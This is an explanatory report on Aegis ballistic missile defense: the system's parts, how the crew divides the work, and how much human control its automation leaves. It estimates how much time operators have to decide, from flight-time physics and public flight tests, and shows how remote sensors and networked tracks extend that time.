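# Engagement timelines and operator judgment in Aegis ballistic missile defense

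## The ship, the interceptor and the people who operate them

In Aegis ballistic missile defense, US Navy cruisers and destroyers shoot down ballistic missiles, which coast to their targets after a rocket boosts them upward. The ships use Aegis, a combat system that links their radar, computers and missiles and can automate parts of an engagement. The Navy developed Aegis in the 1970s to defend against aircraft and cruise missiles, first sent it to sea in 1983, and adapted it to ballistic missiles in the early 2000s.

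An intercept typically begins when a satellite detects the heat of a missile's exhaust. C2BMC, the network that passes missile tracks between American sensors, headquarters and weapons, relays the warning to a destroyer hundreds of miles away. The destroyer's radar finds the missile as it climbs, and the ship's computers calculate where it will come down and whether an interceptor can reach it first. The crew then orders the launch of an SM-3 interceptor, which climbs out of the atmosphere and drops its spent rocket stages one by one. The remaining part, a small guided vehicle without explosives, steers itself into the path of the warhead and destroys it by collision.

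Aegis crews have fired SM-3 interceptors in combat since April 2024. During Iran's attack on Israel that month, the destroyers USS Arleigh Burke and USS Carney fired between four and seven of them from the eastern Mediterranean, according to a press report reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD) Program* (2025). Two years later, Collins (2026), the general who directs the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, told Congress that the newest version of the interceptor had also been used in combat for the first time. He added that Aegis destroyers were intercepting missiles in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in early 2026. He praised the results in his statement but gave no count of hits and misses.

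### How a ballistic missile flies

Engineers divide the flight into three phases. In the first, the boost phase, the rocket motors burn for about a minute on a small missile and up to about five minutes on the largest. The bright exhaust is easy to detect from space, but the missile is still accelerating, so nobody can yet say exactly where it will land.

The midcourse phase begins when the missile's motors stop. The missile then coasts along an arc, mostly above the atmosphere, and its path depends almost entirely on gravity. A computer that knows the missile's position and velocity at one moment can therefore calculate where it will be several minutes later, which makes it possible to send an interceptor to meet it in space. The warhead can be hard to pick out, however, because without air to slow anything down, it travels with the spent rocket body, loose fragments and perhaps decoys,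 all at about the same speed. Some missiles also maneuver instead of simply coasting, and Collins told Congress that defenders must now assume that any threat missile can maneuver in every phase.

In the terminal phase the warhead falls back into the atmosphere. Air resistance slows the lighter objects falling with it and exposes the warhead, but by then the warhead is about a minute or less from impact.

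Aegis ships carry a different interceptor for each of the last two phases of a ballistic missile's flight. The SM-3 hits the missile in midcourse, above the atmosphere. The SM-6 works in the terminal phase, inside the atmosphere, and explodes near the missile instead of hitting it.

The second way to sort ballistic missiles is by range. A missile that flies farther must leave its boost phase faster, and it usually climbs higher and stays up longer. The usual American boundaries are these:

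| Class | Range | Example | What Aegis can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short-range | under 1,000 km (620 miles) | Fateh-110 (Iran) | Intercept in midcourse or terminal phase |
| Medium-range | 1,000 to 3,000 km | DF-21D (China) | Intercept in midcourse; some terminal capability |
| Intermediate-range | 3,000 to 5,500 km | DF-26 (China) | Intercept in midcourse |
| Intercontinental | over 5,500 km (3,400 miles) | Minuteman III (United States) | Track; one successful test intercept, in 2020 |

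The last column follows the Missile Defense Agency's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Budget Estimates*, which list Aegis as able to track missiles of all ranges but destroy only the first three classes. The 2020 test used a target that imitated an intercontinental missile. Iran and Israel are roughly 1,000 kilometers apart at their closest, so most of the missiles Aegis crews have faced over Israel have been medium-range.

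### The parts of the system

The ship's main sensor is a radar of the SPY family. Most ships carry the SPY-1, and the newest destroyers carry the more capable SPY-6. The SPY-1 has four fixed, flat antenna faces on the superstructure, each pointing in a different direction. It steers its beams electronically, so it can shift from one part of the sky to another almost instantly and track many objects while searching for more. Its energy is limited, however, and tracking a distant object in space leaves less of it for finding aircraft.

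A computer element called Command and Decision combines radar returns with reports from other sensors into tracks. A track is the computer's running estimate of an object's position and velocity, including the uncertainty of that estimate. Most of what the crew knows about a target is its track and some labels attached to it. Command and Decision also helps identify each object, ranks the threatening ones and matches them to weapons. Officers can load it beforehand with doctrine statements, which are if-then rules that set how much of this work proceeds automatically. A companion element, weapons control, calculates when to launch and sends guidance to the missile in flight.

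Ballistic missile defense was at first an awkward addition to Aegis. *Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense*, a reference page from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives roughly this history. The original computers could not carry the extra load, so engineers plugged in separate commercial machines. A ship on missile defense patrol could then do little else, and its ability to defend even itself against aircraft and cruise missiles suffered badly. A later version restored some self-defense, but ships usually had to work in pairs, one watching space and the other the air around them. Baseline 9, a generation of Aegis software and hardware, put both jobs on the same computers and let one ship do them nearly simultaneously. That removed a technical limit, but it also meant that a single crew could now face both kinds of attack at once.

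The missiles stand upright below deck in the cells of the Mark 41 vertical launching system. A destroyer has 90 or 96 cells and a cruiser has 122. The cells are divided among all the ship's missiles before it sails, including the Tomahawks it fires at land targets, and the ship normally has to go into port to refill them. If the crew fires an SM-3 at a missile that was going to fall into the sea, they have one fewer for the next salvo.

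The SM-3 has three rocket stages and a kill vehicle, the guided part that collides with the target. The first two stages, which come from an older air defense missile, lift the interceptor off the ship and through the atmosphere. The third pushes it through space toward the predicted meeting point. The kill vehicle then separates, detects the target with a heat-sensing seeker and fires small thrusters to correct its course.

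Three versions of the interceptor are in use. Block IB has a better seeker than Block IA, one that works in two infrared bands. Block IIA, which the United States developed with Japan, is 21 inches across for its whole length, while the earlier versions narrow to 13.5 inches above the booster. The extra width makes room for more fuel, which makes the missile faster and lets one ship defend a much larger area. The Department of War proposes to buy 78 Block IB and 136 Block IIA missiles in fiscal year 2027, according to its *FY 2027 Program Acquisition Costs by Weapon System*.

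Aegis Ashore is the land-based version of the system. The Navy has two operational sites, at Deveselu in Romania and Redzikowo in Poland, and a test site in Hawaii. The European sites can each hold up to 24 SM-3s and form part of NATO's missile defense. Their crews use the same kind of radar and computers as crews at sea but cannot move closer to a threat.

Not every Aegis ship can engage ballistic missiles. CSIS counted 83 Aegis ships as of 2025, 76 of them destroyers and seven cruisers. The latest official figure for those capable of missile defense is a mid-2025 Missile Defense Agency projection of 63 by the end of September 2026. In testimony for the agency, Williams (2023) put the number then in service at 49, so the projection implied 14 more ships in under three years. Some of the fleet is always in maintenance or training, so the number on station is much smaller than either figure.

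### The room where the crew fights

The crew runs an engagement from the combat information center, a darkened, windowless room inside the ship with rows of consoles and several large displays. An SM-3 meets its target in space, too far away to see from the ship, so the crew follows the attack only through symbols and numbers on the displays and voices on a headset.

The commanding officer is responsible for everything the ship fires but cannot be in the center day and night. On each watch, a tactical action officer runs the center and fights the ship on the commanding officer's behalf. This is usually an experienced officer who also heads one of the ship's departments. When an attack comes without warning, the tactical action officer may be the most senior person at a console in the first minutes.

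The tactical action officer works with several specialists. An air warfare coordinator manages the defense against everything that flies. A radar system controller adjusts how the SPY radar's resources are allocated, for instance by concentrating them on the sector from which a launch is likely. A missile system supervisor monitors the launchers and interceptors and carries out firing orders. Others check the identity of tracks or manage the data links that bring in tracks from elsewhere. Titles and duties vary with the ship and its mission, but in general each operator follows one part of the problem closely, and the tactical action officer has to combine their information.

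The team also has to deal with aircraft, cruise missiles and drones. The ship uses the SM-2 and SM-6 against them at longer distances, the Evolved SeaSparrow Missile closer in and, as a last resort, Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with its own radar. There can be a lot of this other work, as there was in the deployments of 2026. *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026) reports, from Navy figures, that USS Spruance destroyed 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles. The same ship launched dozens of Tomahawks, helped enforce a blockade and disabled a cargo vessel. USS Frank E. Petersen Jr., another destroyer in the same carrier group, fended off scores of Iranian missiles and drones in a ten-month deployment, according to *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home* (Hlad, 2026).

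Neither report describes what happened at the consoles, but a ballistic missile warning in such a campaign probably reaches people who are already busy and possibly tired.

### Three degrees of human involvement

How much the operators control depends partly on how they set the system. Writers on military automation commonly distinguish three arrangements, and the 2023 version of the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, makes similar distinctions.

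A semi-autonomous weapon needs a person to authorize each shot. It may find and track the target, recommend an interceptor and calculate when to launch, but it does not fire until someone selects that target for attack. People often call this having a human "in the loop". An SM-3 launch that waits for an officer's order is an example.

A supervised autonomous weapon selects and fires at targets without human approval, while a person "on the loop" watches and can stop it. Phalanx works this way in its automatic mode, and so does Aegis in its Auto-Special setting, where it fires at tracks that meet set criteria.

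An unsupervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets with nobody able to intervene. The usual example is the Israeli Harpy, a drone that loiters over an area, searches for radar signals and dives on the source. Its operators choose the area and the kind of target before launch, but not the particular radar it hits.

The SM-3 does not fit perfectly into any of these categories. Even when an officer has ordered the shot, the kill vehicle steers itself in the last seconds, which no person could do, and it has to home on the warhead among other objects coasting nearby. The directive still classes homing missiles of this kind as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target or group of targets beforehand. The label reflects who started the attack, regardless of how well that person understood it.

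Under the directive, the operator of a supervised weapon must be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even when the weapon has malfunctioned. The operator therefore needs both a way to stop the weapon and enough time to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and act, but the whole engagement against a ballistic missile may last only minutes.

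## How much time a ballistic missile's flight leaves for a decision

The time available for a decision depends mainly on how far the missile flies. Once its motors stop, gravity almost entirely determines its path, so high-school physics gives a fair estimate of the flight time. The exact performance of the SM-3 and the SPY radar is classified, so outsiders have to assume round numbers for both.

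### Flight time and height

Suppose the ground is flat, there is no air, and gravity has a constant strength g of 9.81 meters per second squared. A missile leaves the ground at full speed v and at an angle θ. Its initial upward speed is v sin θ, and gravity reduces it by 9.81 meters per second every second. The missile therefore climbs for v sin θ / g seconds and takes the same time to fall. It moves forward at v cos θ throughout the flight, so its range R is 2v² sin θ cos θ / g.

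For a given speed the range is greatest at 45 degrees, where it equals v²/g. Engineers call this the minimum-energy trajectory, since no other path reaches the same distance with so little speed. Setting θ to 45 degrees and eliminating v leaves two short formulas:

- Flight time ≈ √(2R/g)
- Peak height ≈ R/4

A missile with a range of 1,000 kilometers, roughly the shortest distance from Iran to Israel, flies for about 7.5 minutes and peaks at an altitude of about 250 kilometers. A missile with a range of 300 kilometers, such as the Fateh-110, flies for about four minutes and peaks at about 75 kilometers. Flight time increases with the square root of range, so a missile with four times the range flies for only twice as long.

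The peak height matters as much as the time, because the SM-3 works only above the atmosphere. Its minimum altitude is secret, but 100 kilometers is a reasonable assumption. The larger interceptors that defend the American homeland have a similar minimum because their heat-sensing seekers need to be above the atmosphere to work reliably, according to the National Research Council's *Making Sense of Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012), a study that Congress requested. A missile that peaks at a quarter of its range needs a range of more than 400 kilometers to rise above 100 kilometers. The 300-kilometer missile never gets that high, so an SM-3 crew could not hit it even with unlimited time to decide.

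Naval planners saw this limit before the SM-3 entered service. *Theater Ballistic Missile Defense from the Sea*, a study by Swicker from the late 1990s, advised commanders to give ships other work if the enemy had only short-range missiles with low peaks. A ship today needs the SM-6 against those missiles. The Navy also used the SM-6 to intercept a longer-range target late in its descent in a March 2023 test (Wright, 2023, *MDA Test Successfully Intercepts Ballistic Missile Target*).

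### How far to trust the formula

Cerf explains in *Space Trajectories. Flat Earth Solutions* that flat-Earth solutions are good for quick order-of-magnitude estimates. Their errors grow with range because the ground curves away beneath the missile, which then has farther to fall. The curvature adds only about 20 seconds to the flight of a 1,000-kilometer missile. At 5,600 kilometers, the flat-Earth formula gives about 18 minutes, while the National Research Council puts the flight at about 24. The formula is too crude for intercontinental missiles. In *Approximations for the range of ballistic missiles*, Snyder (1987) compared five better formulas that still avoid the full orbital calculation.

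The formula also leaves out the time the missile takes to reach full speed. A real missile accelerates for roughly its first minute, which adds about half a minute to the flight if it gains speed evenly. Air resistance adds a little more at the end. A real 1,000-kilometer flight probably lasts between eight and nine minutes, so the 7.5-minute figure slightly understates the time the defender has.

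The attacker's choice of path can greatly change the flight time. For a range R, launch angle θ and gravitational acceleration g, the flight time is √(2R tan θ / g) and the peak height is R tan θ / 4, so a steep, or lofted, path takes longer to cover the same distance. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Range of the North Korean KN-11 Sub-Launched Missile* reconstructs a 2016 test in which the missile flew 500 kilometers and peaked at about 550. The same missile could have flown about 1,250 kilometers on a standard path. The formula gives a flight time of about 11 minutes for the lofted test, twice as long as an efficient flight over the same distance. The extra time does not always help the defender, because a lofted missile may pass above the interceptor's reach.

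A flat, or depressed, path does the opposite. Suppose the attacker fires at a target 1,000 kilometers away at 30 degrees instead of 45. The missile needs about 7 percent more speed, so it must be a design that could fly some 1,150 kilometers at its best angle. The flight shrinks from 450 seconds to about 340, and the peak drops from 250 kilometers to about 145. The missile falls below 100 kilometers after roughly 265 seconds, compared with 400 at 45 degrees.

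Flat paths have drawbacks for the attacker too, including stress on the rocket, heating of the warhead and lost accuracy. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, accounted for these effects in American and ex-Soviet submarine missiles and still judged that existing missiles could attack bomber bases this way at up to about 2,000 kilometers. They studied nuclear attack on bombers, but the same physics applies to a regional missile with range to spare.

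### Decision time

Most of the flight is unavailable to the people who decide. Nobody can sensibly order a launch before the system has a track accurate enough to aim an interceptor, and an order that comes too late for the interceptor to arrive is worthless. Decision time is what remains between those two moments:

Decision time = latest useful intercept − interceptor's flight time − moment when a firing-quality track exists

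All times run from the launch of the attacking missile. For the 1,000-kilometer case, three assumed numbers give a baseline:

- The latest useful intercept comes at 400 seconds, when the missile drops back through 100 kilometers.
- The interceptor needs 150 seconds to get there.
- A track good enough to fire on exists at 150 seconds.

The crew has 100 seconds (400 − 150 − 150) to decide and fire, from 150 to 250 seconds after the enemy launch. That is less than a quarter of the seven-and-a-half-minute flight, and the crew also has to pass messages and press buttons in that time.

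The first number follows from the geometry and the assumed floor. The other two are guesses, though public test reports make 150 seconds of interceptor flight look reasonable. The answer is a small difference between larger numbers, so small errors in them can change it a lot. If each of the three is off by 30 seconds, the crew could have as little as 10 seconds or as much as 190. The baseline is much more useful for seeing what changes the answer than for estimating how much time any real crew has had.

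The result can also be negative, meaning that the defense fails even if nobody takes time to decide. The clearest example is trying to hit a missile during its boost phase. The National Research Council assumed that sensors would detect a launch after 30 to 45 seconds, depending on the fuel, and that the defender would need about 15 more seconds to choose a rough aim point. To fire at once, the commander on the spot would need permission in advance. The committee found that even with no delay for permission, interceptors could not reach most missiles in time from any place where a ship or battery could safely wait.

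### What changes the answer

Range has the strongest effect. In the table, the interceptor's flight and the track each take 150 seconds, and only the attacking missile changes. Times are rounded to the nearest five seconds.

| Missile range | Flight time | Peak height | Falls below 100 km at | Decision time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 km | 245 s | 75 km | never above it | none |
| 600 km | 350 s | 150 km | 275 s | none (25 s too late) |
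| 1,000 km | 450 s | 250 km | 400 s | 100 s |
| 1,500 km | 555 s | 375 km | 515 s | 215 s |
| 2,000 km | 640 s | 500 km | 605 s | 305 s |

Doubling the range from 1,000 to 2,000 kilometers adds only 190 seconds to the flight but triples the decision time, because the calculation treats the time for tracking and for the interceptor's flight as fixed. In practice, a missile from farther away may take longer to come within the ship's radar range, which would use up part of the gain. Any sensor that supplies a firing-quality track a minute sooner adds a minute of decision time in every row where an SM-3 can reach the missile.

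The ship's position affects both assumed times. If the SM-3 averages 2 kilometers per second, it travels 300 kilometers in 150 seconds. If the ship is 400 kilometers from the intercept point, the interceptor needs 200 seconds, which leaves 50 for the decision. At 500 kilometers, no time is left. Moving the ship closer helps only up to a point, because the interceptor must burn through its stages and release the kill vehicle before it can hit the target.

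For an interceptor traveling at 2 kilometers per second, every ten seconds of delay before launch reduces the distance it can cover in time by about 20 kilometers. The National Research Council likewise lists delay in authorizing a launch among the factors that shrink the area the homeland interceptors can cover.

Sailing closer to the enemy's launch site does not necessarily give a captain more time. It does help the radar, because an echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so halving the distance makes it sixteen times stronger. Swicker wanted ships well forward because an early first intercept leaves time to see whether it worked. But a missile that has passed a forward ship is flying away from it about as fast as an SM-3 can chase. If the missile leaves the interceptor's reach at 300 seconds, then 300 − 150 − 150 leaves no time for a decision, unless the better view also produces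 an earlier track.

The radar may be the tighter limit. In simulations of North Korean missiles fired at Japan, the National Research Council varied the speed of a ship's interceptor from 3 to 4.5 kilometers per second. When the ship's own radar had to finish the engagement, the extra speed did not enlarge the defended area, because the missile was still beyond the radar's range during the time a faster interceptor could have used.

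An officer has less time to judge each missile when several arrive in a salvo, and the National Research Council thought any attacking missile would probably be part of one. If five arrive together and the officer considers each separately, the baseline's 100 seconds become 20 seconds each. If they arrive 30 seconds apart, each has its own 100-second window, but the windows overlap, so the officer must decide on one missile every 30 seconds to keep up. The officer could instead order the crew to engage the whole group, which takes no longer than a single decision, but would then not examine each track separately and could miss a mistaken one.

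A crew also needs more time if it wants to wait for the first result and fire again only after a miss, because two interceptor flights must then fit before the deadline. With ten seconds to judge the first result, the baseline case becomes 400 − 150 − 10 − 150 − 150, which is 60 seconds too few. The crew must fire two interceptors at once or accept a single shot. Against the 2,000-kilometer missile, the same calculation leaves 145 seconds, enough for both a decision and a second try. A crew with little time is therefore also likely to use more interceptors per target.

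### What tests and studies report

Official accounts of flight tests give a few actual times. In November 2007, the cruiser USS Lake Erie fired two SM-3s at two short-range targets about two minutes after the targets launched and hit both about two minutes later, more than 100 miles up, according to a Missile Defense Agency account reprinted by DefenceTalk. In a later test, the Japanese destroyer Myoko fired about four minutes after a medium-range target launched and hit it about three minutes after that, according to an agency release quoted in The Garden Island, a Hawaiian newspaper. An SM-3 from another Japanese destroyer, the Chokai, flew for two minutes before missing its target, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance.

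These interceptor flights lasted two to three minutes, which is consistent with the assumed 150 seconds. The launches at about two and four minutes came near the start and end of the baseline's firing window. The reports show when crews fired, but not how long they could have waited. The crews also knew that a test was under way, and their ship was suitably placed for it.

The fullest public timeline comes from a National Research Council simulation of an intercontinental missile flying from the Middle East to the American East Coast. The defense is hypothetical, with a radar in Azerbaijan and fast interceptors in Poland and Maine.

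| Seconds after launch | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | A satellite reports the launch |
| 125 | The forward radar begins tracking |
| 180 | The missile's motors burn out |
| 190 | The first interceptor leaves Poland |
| 516 | First chance to intercept |
| 742 | Second chance |
| 1,381 | Third chance |
| 1,682 | Fourth chance |
| 2,021 | Missile falls below the lowest intercept altitude |
| 2,050 | Missile lands |

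The first interceptor launches only 65 seconds after the radar starts tracking and 10 seconds after the motors stop. These times are modeling assumptions about how soon a launch could be useful, and the committee did not measure how quickly any commander would approve one. Still, a launch at 190 seconds would fall inside the Aegis baseline's window of 150 to 250 seconds. A quick decision is as useful to the homeland defender as to the ship, but a slow one has different consequences for each.

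### Why a homeland commander can wait

In the simulation, the last interceptor takes 271 seconds to reach its target. Another that took about as long could launch as late as 1,750 seconds, 26 minutes after the first possible launch, and still arrive before the missile fell too low. But a commander who waited that long would have only one shot to protect a city. A more realistic choice is to hold fire until 772 seconds, when the third interceptor launches in the simulation. That is nearly ten minutes after the first opportunity, and two chances remain.

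Official descriptions of the existing homeland defense allow less time. *Understanding the Indications and Warning Efforts of U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense* (Hensley, Caviness and colleagues, 2015) gives an intercontinental missile a total flight time of less than 30 minutes, up to 20 of them in midcourse. The National Research Council gives about 40 minutes for a maximum-range shot from Iran and 34 in its simulation. Differences in distance and path probably explain most of the gap. Hensley and colleagues also write that the decision to engage must come within minutes of launch. This can be true even of a long flight, because the commander must first establish that the missile threatens the United States and then leave the interceptor time to travel.

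A ship under direct attack may have far less time. The SM-3 cannot reach the 300-kilometer missile, so if one is aimed at the ship, the crew must use an SM-6. Suppose the interceptor has to hit by the time the missile falls to 20 kilometers, about 230 seconds after launch, and needs 25 seconds to get there. The crew must then fire by about 205 seconds. If they have a firing-quality track at 150 seconds, they have 55 seconds to decide. If the radar is busy with aircraft and the track comes at 190 seconds, they have 15 seconds, or seven to eight seconds per missile if two arrive together.

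The Navy has planned for margins this thin. *Improving Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense Command and Control* (Williams, 2011), by a retired vice admiral, mentions cases in which a ship "may have an engagement window of mere seconds", but gives no calculation. An engagement window is the period in which a launch can succeed, which differs from decision time because it may open long after the crew first sees the missile. A missile with a 1,000-kilometer range aimed at a ship takes only about 50 seconds to fall from 100 kilometers to the sea, so the chance to use an SM-6 is brief. But if the ship has a track 150 seconds after launch, the crew will have watched the missile for about four minutes before it falls to 100 kilometers, and the captain can decide whether to fire before the window opens. If the ship gets a track only as the window opens, the only time to deliberate is before the enemy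 launches.

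## How distant radars and satellites give the crew more time

In the baseline example, a missile with a range of 1,000 kilometers leaves the crew 100 seconds to decide, because the ship has no track good enough to fire on until 150 seconds after launch. A sensor nearer the launch site can supply that track sooner, partly because the Earth's curvature hides a low missile from a distant radar. A ship 800 kilometers from the launcher cannot detect the missile until it has climbed about 50 kilometers, while a radar 200 kilometers away can detect it at about 3 kilometers. At equal power, the nearer radar also receives an echo 256 times stronger.

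Ships cannot always get close to likely launch areas, so the United States puts radars on friendly territory nearby and keeps infrared satellites overhead. C2BMC connects both to the ships.

### From launch to firing solution

The first report of a launch usually comes from a satellite. The main American warning satellites orbit about 22,000 miles up, where each can continuously watch the same part of the Earth for the heat of rocket exhaust, according to *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress.

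*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes how that heat becomes a warning under a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction. Newer procedures may have replaced parts of it. At that time, crews in Colorado and at smaller ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan processed the satellite data. The overseas stations could receive the data directly from the satellites and put it into Link 16, the data link that American and allied ships and aircraft share. An operator also opened a voice conference and announced whether there was one launch or several, and from which country. The warning messages had to include an estimated impact time and the area at risk.

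Satellite warning is enough to send people to shelters, but usually not enough to aim an interceptor. The missile's exhaust disappears when its motors stop, and a single satellite measures the direction of a hot object but not its distance.

A forward radar, usually the transportable AN/TPY-2, fills the gap. The United States had placed AN/TPY-2 radars in Japan and Israel by 2011, according to *C2BMC*, a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office. Specialists at a regional headquarters use the C2BMC command-and-control system to direct the radar's search. The radar measures both distance and direction, and it forms a track after several measurements.

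C2BMC then matches the radar's track to the reported launch, selects tracks to forward and sends them to the ship over Link 16. In the version that DOT&E assessed in 2011, each weapon system still planned its own engagement.

Captain Mike Anderson, then the technical director of Aegis ballistic missile defense, described the ship's part in a slide presentation to naval engineers (Anderson (2011), *ASNE BMD Panel*). The incoming message gives the target's position and velocity and rates the track's quality. The ship's computer predicts where the missile came from and where it will land, and requests more detailed uncertainty data. After an order to engage, the computer works out a firing solution, which is a launch time and a course that bring the interceptor and the target to the same point. It recommends when to fire, prepares the missile and launches it.

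### What makes a track good enough to fire on

A track always contains some error in both position and velocity. The velocity error matters more the further ahead the computer projects the track, because its effect on the predicted position grows with time, while the effect of the position error stays roughly the same. If p is the position error, s the velocity error and t the number of seconds ahead, the error in the predicted position is roughly √(p² + (st)²), provided the two errors are independent.

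If the radar measures the missile's position to within 100 meters and its velocity to within 5 meters per second, the error in the predicted position grows to about 760 meters over a 150-second interceptor flight. With a velocity error of 20 meters per second, it grows to about 3 kilometers. The kill vehicle carries only enough fuel to correct a limited error, and the exact limit is secret, but it might reach the target in the first case and not in the second.

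The detailed uncertainty figures that the ship requests are called the covariance. They describe how large the error is in each direction and how the errors are related. A radar typically measures distance much better than angle, so the region where the missile might be is roughly pancake-shaped. The computer can use that shape to estimate whether an interceptor can cover the whole region. The shape also helps the computer combine data from two sensors, because a second radar viewing the missile from the side can shrink the region to a small patch.

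The age of a track also matters, but it adds little error while the missile is coasting, because the message includes the time of the measurement and the computer can calculate where the missile has gone since. A missile with a 1,000-kilometer range leaves its boost phase at about 3.1 kilometers per second, so it travels some 15 kilometers in five seconds. If the velocity measurement is off by 5 meters per second, the calculated position is off by only another 25 meters after those five seconds.

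That correction fails if the missile is still accelerating or can maneuver. A missile that unexpectedly turns at twice the acceleration of gravity will be about a kilometer from its predicted position after ten seconds. The problem is worse during boost, because a missile that reaches 3.1 kilometers per second in a minute gains an average of about 50 meters per second every second. Once it reaches 3.1 kilometers per second, burning for one more second adds more than 30 kilometers to its range.

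The ship can fire its first interceptor on an imperfect track because it can send corrections while the interceptor climbs. That track may still be too uncertain to finish the engagement, so it matters which sensor will supply better data later.

### What the crew can check with its own radar

The ship can use a distant sensor's information in three ways, and they differ in how much the crew can verify.

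A remote track used as a cue only directs the ship's radar to part of the sky. The radar concentrates its energy there instead of searching a wide sector, so it usually finds the missile sooner. The crew fires on the ship's own track, so before launching it can check that an object is there, that it is moving like a ballistic missile and that its path agrees with the remote report. If the cue is wrong, the radar finds nothing and the crew loses some radar time. Even with a correct cue, the crew must wait to fire until the missile comes within the ship's radar range.

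Launch on remote removes that wait because the crew fires on the other sensor's track, and the ship's radar finds the target while the interceptor is in flight. The computer compares the two tracks and then guides the interceptor with the ship's own data. The crew gets the same check as with a cue, but only after firing. The ship can correct the interceptor's course if the remote track was slightly off, but if there was no target, the crew finds out too late to avoid wasting the interceptor.

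In engage on remote, the ship's radar never has to detect the target. The radar still tracks the ship's interceptor and sends it guidance, as Anderson describes, but the target data in that guidance comes from outside the ship. The crew can check whether the track follows a ballistic path, whether it began at a plausible launch site and whether a satellite reported a launch there at the right time. These checks help show whether the information is consistent, but all of it comes over the network. None of the ship's own sensors observes the target until the kill vehicle's seeker detects it.

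After the intercept, the firing ship's crew is supposed to judge whether the target was destroyed, in case they need to shoot again. If the ship's radar cannot detect the target, they presumably have to rely on remote sensors for that judgment too.

### Three flight tests

American tests moved through these arrangements over about eight years. Each hit its target, but what they reveal about time is limited.

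The April 2011 test FTM-15 used a forward radar. The Missile Defense Agency's *Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense FTM-15 Fact Sheet*, issued before the test, describes the plan. An intermediate-range target would be launched from Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, and the AN/TPY-2 radar on Wake Island would track it. C2BMC in Hawaii would forward the track to the destroyer USS O'Kane. The crew would then use the track to launch an SM-3 Block IA and guide it early in its flight, until the ship's own radar found the target.

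The ship made the intercept, and DOT&E's *Aegis BMD* for fiscal year 2011 describes it as the first by a ship set to allow remote engagements. The Missile Defense Agency later said that the networked data had tripled the system's original design range for intercepts. Nobody published how many seconds earlier the crew had fired. The agency kept the launch time secret from the participants, which made the test more realistic. But the scenario began with intelligence that an attack was coming, and the radar's search plan relied on that intelligence. The radar might not have tracked a surprise launch from an unexpected place as early.

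The crew also depended on people outside the ship. Soldiers from an Army missile defense command controlled the radar, and C2BMC selected which of the radar's tracks to send. DOT&E judged that Aegis still needed to exchange tracks "of sufficient quality" more reliably before the planned defense of Europe could depend on it.

In FTM-20, a February 2013 test, two experimental satellites with visible-light and infrared sensors replaced the forward radar and tracked a medium-range target launched from Hawaii. The Missile Defense Agency planned for the cruiser USS Lake Erie to launch an interceptor using their data before its own radar detected the target. The ship hit the target using the satellites' data, according to DOT&E's *Aegis BMD* for fiscal year 2013. The test showed that satellites could give a ship the track it needed to launch even with no forward radar within range.

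The target was easy in one respect, because its warhead stayed attached to the rocket and the defenders did not have to pick it out from other pieces. The satellites were also demonstrators, and two of them could not watch every region where a missile might appear. That same year, DOT&E wrote that ground tests of an older Aegis version "routinely demonstrated" problems in coordination between parts of the missile defense system.

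In the FTI-03 test in December 2018, Aegis planned and carried out an engagement without detecting the target on its own radar, according to Lockheed Martin (2019), the main contractor for both Aegis and C2BMC. The Missile Defense Agency's *SM-3 Block IIA Launched from Aegis Ashore* (2018) reports that an Air Force transport plane dropped an intermediate-range target thousands of miles southwest of the Aegis Ashore test site in Hawaii, and sailors there launched an SM-3 Block IIA. C2BMC linked sensors on the ground, in the air and in space. CSIS's *US Successfully Intercepts IRBM Target in SM-3 IIA Test* reports that an agency spokesman also confirmed that the test used another sensor's track.

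Six weeks before FTI-03, the same type of interceptor hit a medium-range target using the local radar, according to the Arms Control Association's *Advances Made in Aegis Intercept Test*. The targets had different ranges, so we can't tell from comparing the two tests how much time the remote data saved. FTI-03 showed that an Aegis crew can complete an intercept using only remote sensors. Lockheed Martin says this capability reached the American commands for Europe and the Middle East in fiscal year 2019.

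### What an earlier track is worth

Suppose that, in the baseline example, a forward radar supplies a firing-quality track at 90 seconds instead of 150. This assumption is reasonable because the missile's motors stop after about a minute, which leaves the radar and network about 30 seconds to measure the missile's path and pass it on. The crew can then fire at any time between 90 and 250 seconds after the enemy launch, which gives it 400 − 150 − 90 = 160 seconds to decide, up from 100.

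Distant radars and satellites let the crew start earlier but don't change the deadline, so any network delay reduces the time gained. If forwarding the track takes ten seconds longer than expected, the crew has 150 seconds instead of 160.

Firing, waiting for the result and firing again takes much more time. To hit at 400 seconds, the second interceptor must leave by 250. If judging the first shot takes 20 seconds, the first interceptor must reach the target by 230, so it must leave by 80. Even with a forward radar, the crew has no firing-quality track until 90, so it would be ten seconds too late even if it decided instantly.

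The table applies the same assumptions to other ranges.

| Missile range | Decision time, track at 150 s | Decision time, track at 90 s | Decision time with a second shot, track at 90 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 km | none | none | none |
| 600 km | none (25 s too late) | 35 s | none (135 s too late) |
| 1,000 km | 100 s | 160 s | none (10 s too late) |
| 1,500 km | 215 s | 275 s | 105 s |
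| 2,000 km | 305 s | 365 s | 195 s |

The extra minute makes the greatest difference at 600 kilometers, where it turns an impossible engagement into one with 35 seconds to decide.

Shortening the interceptor's flight is a better way to get a second shot at the 1,000-kilometer missile than improving the sensor. If each flight takes 120 seconds, the first launch can wait until 140 seconds, which leaves 50 seconds to decide after the track appears. This requires a faster interceptor or a better-placed ship. A better sensor alone would not be enough, because a track at 50 seconds would leave 30 seconds to decide but the missile's motors would still be burning.

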